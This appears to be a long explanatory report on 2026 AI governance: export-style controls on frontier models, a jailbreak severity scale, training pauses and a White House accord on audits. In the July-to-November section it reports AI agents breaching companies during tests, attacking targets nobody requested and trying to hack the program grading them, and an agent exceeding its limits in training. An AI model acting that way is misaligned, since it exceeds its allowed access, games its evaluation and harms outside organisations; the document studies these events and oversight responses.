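The developer can narrow the margin again later. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. On 7 August the company announced a retrained classifier that, in the company's tests, cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. It has also promised to refine the cyber classifier, but the August announcement gives no similar figure for it.

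### The request to OpenAI

On 24 June, while Fable was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The Information reported this, citing two people familiar with the meeting. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science and technology policy office. Officials wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release, according to Quartz (2026).

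Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, was milder. It describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that officials had seen a list. Altman's remark is better evidence of what happened, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reported that the government had approved the companies. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected limits this strict.

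OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast with Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). No law required it to agree. But officials with power over OpenAI had just helped to keep a competitor's best model off the market, and under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Vullo*, an official's power over the recipient of a request helps determine whether the request is a threat. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI. The company said it agreed because this was the best route to a broad release within weeks, but it might have given the same reason if it had feared an order.

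In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. A developer that heard this could hardly regard the process as optional. But he testified after GPT-5.6 was public, so his testimony does not show what OpenAI believed in June.

The officials had some reason to be careful. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, but fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. A short preview was also much milder than the order against Anthropic and resembled what Anthropic had chosen to do with Mythos Preview in April.

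OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. John Coleman of FIRE, a free-speech group, called the government's recent moves a "power grab" and warned that a few people would control a powerful technology without democratic accountability.

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Before the preview, it had added substantial safeguards, including a classifier that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. It had also run an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI did not credit the government's request for any of this work in its announcement. The preview gave testers more time and customers a chance to report legitimate requests that the model had wrongly refused. The delay is the only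 effect of the request that outsiders can clearly see.

### Gold Eagle and the access lists

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws required by the June executive order. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting reports of flaws and deciding which were most urgent. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department had worked with companies on it. The announcement does not give Gold Eagle any authority over who may use a model.

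CNBC reported on 17 July that officials were dictating which companies could use the newest models, citing two unnamed people in the version carried by ChinaTechNews (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these decisions. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its own programme for cyber defenders. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) treats government approval of the lists as a fact, but it relies on CNBC's sources and so adds no independent evidence.

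A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases. The official called testing and meetings with government experts "voluntary" and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

That was untrue of Anthropic in June. The company needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, which in practice ended everyone's access to Fable. It waited for government approval before restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations. On 30 June, with the controls lifted, it was still working with officials on access for its other Glasswing partners. Altman's description of the GPT-5.6 preview also supports what CNBC's sources said.

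The claim about Gold Eagle is weaker because it comes from one unnamed person and the official announcement describes a different role for Gold Eagle. Officials may have been approving partners through other offices. This was still unresolved in August, when the companies agreed to the White House's testing framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners would stay secret.

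Government approval of partners could help safety if officials know which power companies and banks are most exposed, or notice that a proposed partner has ties to a hostile state. It could also slow the repair of dangerous software flaws. Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5 than the first American partners did, and Americans use a lot of software that foreigners write and maintain.

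On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, called this "concerning" and warned against rules that the rest of the world would not follow. Approval of American companies' partner lists does not limit who can use a Chinese model.

### A scale for jailbreaks

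In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published a first version within days of the settlement. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) lists the levels, from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical). The scale is modeled on the scoring system that security teams already use for ordinary software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*.

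The scale has four criteria. The last column below applies them to the Amazon bypass, on the assumption that Anthropic's account is accurate.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user gets abilities that would speed up even experts and that other tools lack | Low, because weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, because the technique was narrow |
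| Ease of turning it into an attack | It works in one or two tries and takes little skill | Unclear, because the model wrote exploit code in only one case |
| Ease of finding it | The technique is widely known | Probably high after the publicity |

Such a scale could have made the argument on 12 June more useful. The two sides would first have had to ask what the bypass added to existing tools, and testers could have begun to answer that by running the same tasks on other models. Anthropic says that it will use the scale to decide how quickly to respond to jailbreaks, and that it will start work on the most severe ones as soon as it has confirmed them.

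The scale will be less useful if developers score their own models' jailbreaks, because they benefit from low scores. An outside body such as CAISI could do the scoring instead. No government has yet said publicly what it would do at each level, so a developer could still receive an order like Lutnick's over a low-rated jailbreak.

### What Anthropic promised, and what the shutdown cost

Anthropic also promised on 30 June to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to help them, and tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. It would set up teams for joint research with the government and provide "a significant compute allocation", meaning time on its chips. It would also work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

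The promises about research and compute could do the most for safety, because government testers have far less computing power than the labs. They are also the hardest to check, because Anthropic did not specify an amount of compute, a number of staff or a date. It could therefore keep them with a token contribution.

The others have produced more visible results. The draft scale came out, and Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable. Gold Eagle, which Anthropic had promised to join, was operating by July. The order does not fully explain this cooperation, since Anthropic had already been sharing models with American testers for nearly two years.

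The shutdown itself did some harm. Defenders lost Fable for almost three weeks, and even the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back had been without it for two weeks. Kate Moussouris, a security expert, argued that the controls harmed American cyber defence (reported in Willison, 2026). Attackers and defenders could both switch to other models, but Glasswing's members had lost the tool that Anthropic considered the best for finding flaws. Outside researchers could not look for more serious jailbreaks in Fable while it was offline. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, so any who worked on safeguards would have been unable to test their own work.

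The order may also discourage researchers from reporting flaws, including minor bypasses. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, and as a result Amazon lost a product it sells through its own cloud service. Developers could invite fewer outside testers, or tell officials less about what those testers find.

Anthropic has so far publicly done the opposite by asking for more reports. The settlement gives it another reason to be open, because the controls could return if it hides malicious activity. But Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant enough to report, and the settlement does not bind its competitors.

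A published rule could remove much of the reason to hide flaws, for example if it gave developers a fixed time to repair a minor jailbreak and let officials withdraw a model only for a severe one. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but he also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

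## July to November 2026: AI agents breach outside systems and developers slow themselves down

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into another company's systems. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training, stopped some tests and held back models without any government ordering them to. In June, the Commerce Department and the White House had restricted who could use finished models. The companies' own restrictions also covered training and testing.

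### Breaches during testing

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion a week earlier. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work.

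Other developers then reported breaches by their models, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists by date. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three unnamed organisations. On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked a company during a security test run by the startup Irregular. On 18 September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack.

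All of these breaches happened while developers were testing their models. Officials had been asking for more tests of hacking ability, but such tests are dangerous if the model can reach real companies' systems.

### What each company held back

The table lists the main restraints. OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks.

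| Announced | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| 3 September | OpenAI | General access to GPT-6 Astra, and its full hacking abilities | Days for paying customers, with no end date for the hacking abilities |
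| By 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date |
| 30 September | Google | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | An initial period |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
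| 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in research on later ones, except for safety work | 14 days per model |

The September pause was the broadest, because OpenAI stopped testing its most capable models as well as training them. A few days later the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU reports that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had promised in 2024 to hold back a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. The Astra decision is the closest any developer is publicly known to have come to doing so because of a model's own behaviour. Outsiders can't tell whether the model crossed a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework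 or executives judged it too unreliable.

Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes a "safety case" before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Altman said that earlier safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models. The new practice may matter more than the pauses because it applies before a model has gained the abilities that might make it dangerous, and it can continue after a pause ends.

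Google restricted itself the least of the three. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reported that Google limited access to the new model at first. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and said the last of them led a ranking of coding agents.

Anthropic's delay affects pretraining, the long first stage of training, and the company is using the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Mathur describes new, highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own. Before using an important new training method, it now assesses how safe the method is and how easily people can monitor the result.

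So far the delay has had little effect on customers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the hold on general releases. A company can keep improving its products for months by training an existing model further.

### The two statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay and proposed a law for frontier developers. He still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he argued that the industry had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up.

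Under his proposal, developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it. He also wants "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. In effect, developers would need a licence for the most capable models, and the government would oversee much more of a company's internal work than under the voluntary review that President Trump had set up in June.

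Outside evaluators would work within each company, with access like an employee's. Developers would also have to make matching improvements in safety before training or releasing a model above certain capability thresholds. Amodei gave no values for these thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the US testing centre formerly called CAISI. The real dispute will start when an agency proposes a number, because it is hard to object to a threshold that nobody has defined.

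Amodei's remaining proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He wrote that AI cannot yet do this without people but may be able to soon. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except in safety work. People would study the model during the wait, which an agency could extend. Anthropic's voluntary rule, with a 14-day wait, is much weaker. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year and a 60-day wait about six, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Amodei presents his company's steps as experiments, and the difference between 14 and 60 days suggests that a company will do much less alone than it would accept under a common rule.

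Hours later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable AI becomes compared with people, because an AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if its developer had aligned it perfectly. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve.

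They would also set successive capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and OpenAI calls the measure the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models.

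Perplexity is a better guide to ability than the computing power that California uses to select models, because it measures a result of training rather than the effort put in. It is still a rough guide to danger, since two models can predict text equally well and one can become much better at hacking after further training. The figure also depends on which text the testers choose and how they divide it into pieces, so companies would need a common test to compare their results. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and has decided to publish its own progress on it, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

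The two companies agree on the need for thresholds but not on who should enforce them. Altman and Brockman addressed their standards mainly to other developers and did not call for compulsory government testing. In early June, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman wanted lawmakers to pay for testing at the Commerce Department but not to require approval of models before release. By September he had welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said companies should start without waiting for one. That brought him closer to Amodei, but Amodei would let regulators stop a training run, which Altman has not publicly asked for.

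### Measures of safety effort

Most figures on how much the companies did come from the companies themselves. Anthropic said it had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. These numbers would be more informative alongside the total number of technical staff. The moves are still better evidence of changed priorities than a new policy document, because they took people off work on making models more capable.

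Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret because it depends on both how insecure the systems were and how hard Anthropic searched. Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on a similar scale across the industry.

In November, METR provided an outside estimate of Anthropic's speed of development, but not of safety. Anthropic had invited METR researchers to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they believed that help from AI was a large part of the reason. If the estimate is right, a safety team has about half as long as before to study each level of ability, and Anthropic would need many more people or much better methods to keep up.

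The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is also an outside measure, although its graders rely heavily on what companies publish. Between December 2024 and December 2025, the institute raised OpenAI's grade from D+ to C+ and Anthropic's from C to C+. It changed its criteria between editions, which may explain part of the rise. The grades predate the breaches, so they don't measure the response to them.

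### Official pressure in the same months

Officials also questioned developers during this period, mostly about what had already happened. Axios reported in early September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. By October, the European Commission was also questioning Anthropic and OpenAI. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

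None of these officials is publicly known to have asked for a pause in training. The president opposed a slowdown, so a company that wanted only to please the White House would have kept training. He said in September that the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness*.

### Why the companies slowed down

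The breaches are the best explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in August and September, because in each case the company changed the activity that had gone wrong. OpenAI announced a pause four weeks after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and used the time to work on the weaknesses the attack had exposed in its monitoring and test environments. Anthropic stopped outside tests of hacking ability a month after it disclosed breaches that had happened in tests. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause followed another incident, on 20 September, in which an agent went beyond its limits during training.

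Google's conduct fits this account less well. Its model had hacked three companies in May, but Google announced no comparable pause. Google may have found the breaches only later, or considered them less serious, since nobody has reported a swarm of agents in its case. Breaches may also lead to restraint mainly when the public hears about them quickly.

Fear of regulation may have contributed to the August pauses. The Senate inquiry and the Californian lawsuit came later, so they can't have caused the pauses, but the June order against Anthropic was recent, and both companies could expect new investigations as soon as they disclosed a breach. Pausing first might have made an order less likely. Still, that motive would explain a visible delay to a release better than it would explain changes to internal training, which officials could hardly see.

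By late November, safety legislation had become more likely because Democrats had won sweeping victories in the midterm elections, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. But Anthropic had decided on its delay before the vote. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic said in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". The election therefore cannot explain the delay, though it may have influenced when Amodei publicised it and what he asked of Congress.

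The same document is evidence against the idea that Anthropic slowed down to attract investors, because in it the company listed the delay as a business risk and warned that safety measures might slow it relative to its competitors. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record. A serious breach just before the sale would have been very expensive, so the offering gave Anthropic a reason to be careful. But OpenAI imposed the longest list of restraints even though it had no such deadline, since Altman had ruled out an offering in 2026.

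Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because the price had fallen the week before and index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon.

Staff pressure is most visible at OpenAI, which shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. At Anthropic, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and said that people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years (the exchange is described in Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). Days later, Amodei published his first call for a slowdown. The timing suggests that staff pressure may have influenced him, but Anthropic had already paused some training in August.

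Job candidates can also influence the companies they turn down. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to choose Anthropic, and says the companies then become more interested in those practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much such practices matter to them.

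The November delay needs a further explanation, because Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued for slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up AI development. The second reason fits the November measures well, since Anthropic is guarding the weights of a model more valuable than any before it and limiting how quickly each model can help build the next. METR's estimate gives this explanation some independent support. The second reason is also further than the first from anything governments had done, since the American measures of June dealt with hacking by outsiders and access to finished models.

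Amodei supported regulation before either reason arose. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics of Anthropic argue that it gives up little through its restraint and that its proposals would protect it from competitors. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The article accepts Anthropic's claim that it delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that the products that bring in revenue arrived on time.

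That objection is fair, and it applies equally to OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar weakness. Research that makes models more capable must wait and safety research need not, but the company decides which is which, and the same experiment can serve both purposes.

The critics' usual argument about competition is less convincing. Trent calls the slowdown "a moat", or a barrier to rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that regulation for the few labs that can afford large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and keep everyone else out. But Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small company would face no extra duties until its models approached theirs. Two of his other proposals are the opposite of what a company that only wanted protection would have asked for. He wants to leave states free to pass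 stricter laws, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with the federal rules.

The barrier would matter to a company that was about to catch up, since it would suddenly have to pay for tests and evaluators and wait for months. Amodei also supports three bills to tighten American export controls on technology such as AI chips. These could slow Chinese developers and so allow more time for safety work, but they would also help Anthropic commercially. Le Pogam's point about the regulator is stronger. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this danger is real, and a law that lets officials block training would need to limit when they can do so.

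The companies reply that restraint has hurt them commercially. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead". His best example is Mythos. He says the company held it back from February to June and probably lost a good part of a lead of several months. Outsiders can confirm some of this from the model's restricted launch through Project Glasswing in April. He also called the more recent postponements "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards.

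Neither company has published an estimate of the lost revenue. A loss is still plausible, because Google released four models in the weeks after OpenAI's pause. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose a large part of any lead in six weeks. Such losses would not prove that the motive was purely safety, because a company may also give up six weeks of progress to avoid a theft or lawsuit that would do it more harm.

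Embedded evaluators could settle some of these arguments by checking dates, staffing and test results inside the companies. Anthropic committed to them in September, OpenAI followed, and the White House accord later that month encouraged the practice. Amodei explained the need for them in his September essay, writing of Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators, but according to thezvi, the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

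## September to December 2026: the White House accord and control of model testing

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies promised to check their own models more thoroughly and to have outsiders check that work. Meanwhile the White House was taking more control of the government's own tests. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before UK AISI did, and it had staff at CAISSI, the American testing centre, report to the president's advisers.

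### What the companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 White House pledges, were not among the signatories.

The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits", and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. An internal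 team makes sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives their reports.

If a model in training gets onto the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, the monitoring should detect it. If the monitoring fails, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should report the failure. The board committee should then make sure the company fixes the monitoring.

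The accord's published terms don't specify which models count as frontier models, how strict a "robust" control has to be, how much the auditor may see, or whether anyone will publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The terms also don't require a company to hold back a model that fails an audit, so it could release the model while its board committee was still dealing with the problem.

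Even a willing auditor would have trouble checking the promise about hacking. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. But an agent can do something dangerous on the way to the right result, and an auditor would find that only by going through every step.

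The arrangement resembles how publicly traded companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the accord has no equivalent to the American law that requires those audits, the auditor's opinion that investors can read, or the federal oversight board that inspects audit firms.

### Why a court could not enforce it

No statute or regulation backs the accord, and it contains no penalty. The government also promised the companies nothing in return, so the document would be hard to treat as a contract. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories wrote that they would carry out the four steps whether or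 not anyone required them to, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

Other laws might make parts of the accord enforceable. A company that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit could be sued for deceiving the public, as California alleges OpenAI did, among other things, over the Hugging Face attack. If a large developer adds the accord's steps to its published safety framework, California's SB 53 requires it to follow them for as long as they remain there, so a cautious legal department would leave them out.

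The best defence of the accord is that it includes companies that had resisted similar commitments. Meta had refused to sign the European Code of Practice, but Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step". xAI had weakened its own safety framework in 2025. If both companies give an outside auditor real access, the accord will have secured something that neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 required of them.

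### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord set no dates. On 3 December officials met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and they agreed on the first deadlines. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports most of these deadlines, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will publish a timetable for their internal controls. The table compares the new steps with what some or all of the companies already had to do or had promised.

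| Step | Deadline | Earlier duties and promises |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. |
| Internal team to check the controls | 31 December 2026 | Seven of the 12 safety frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 made no provision for internal audit. |
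| Outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | The European Code normally requires outside evaluation of a model. OpenAI and Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September, before the accord. |
| Meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024. |

The internal controls add least, because the companies already had legal duties in that area. The outside audit adds more, because the auditor is supposed to find out whether a company's monitoring works, whereas European evaluators test the model. Checking the monitoring matters more when the danger is an agent escaping during training. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly safety audits, but SB 53 leaves them voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to give evaluators access, so hiring an auditor would show little about the accord's effect on them. Meta,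 xAI and Nvidia are not known to have made such a promise before, so whether they hire auditors will be a better test.

The deadlines are in an odd order, with the companies due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor that spent January helping to write the standards would then be checking its own work, which California's new registration law for AI auditors forbids. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, and stressed the need for common audit standards. If the forum writes them, the companies will be setting the standards for their own audits.

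The White House also used firmer language for some terms than for others, writing that the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but "will aim to" hold the board meetings. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. The accord does make missed commitments easier to spot, since a journalist can ask on 1 January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the government has announced no consequence for a company that hasn't.

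### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He is a Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry.

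Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

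Some of these people have other business with the companies. Ferguson's agency was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Michael wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, which the company was still fighting in court. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. They know the industry well, but a company in a dispute with one of them has reason to wonder how the task force will treat the information the company discloses.

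The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its report to Trump is therefore due in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include loss of control, which the June executive order largely left out.

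Hindustan Times reports that the charter calls for advice on subjects including standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the danger of excessive regulation. The charter also raises the possibility of legally requiring labs to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. This requirement would fill a gap, because SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. But it would need a threshold for seriousness, because people constantly try to jailbreak popular models and officials could not read a report on every attempt.

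Two Democratic representatives were sceptical of the task force. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity.

### Clayton's case against a pause

Before Trump appointed him, Clayton had ruled out pausing development of more advanced models. He told CNBC on 30 September that other countries would carry on, and said of stopping, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). He later told the Wall Street Journal that being second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, including risks nobody has identified yet.

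This is a serious objection to a pause by American companies alone, especially as Chinese labs had nearly caught up with the best American models on some measures that summer. It is a much weaker objection to shorter delays for a specific repair. OpenAI had by then stopped training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and nothing in Clayton's argument shows how finishing that training with faulty monitoring would have made the country safer. Sacks, by contrast, wrote that tech leaders who wanted to slow down should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". There is no sign that Clayton's remarks discouraged these leaders, since Anthropic announced its delay two months later.

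Clayton also said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing the task to aviation: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." The comparison fits poorly with his own policy, because aviation does not rely on liability law to keep untested aircraft from flying. Federal officials must certify a new airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and the equivalent for AI would be a licence for frontier models.

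### American tests before British ones

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the reports on the request.

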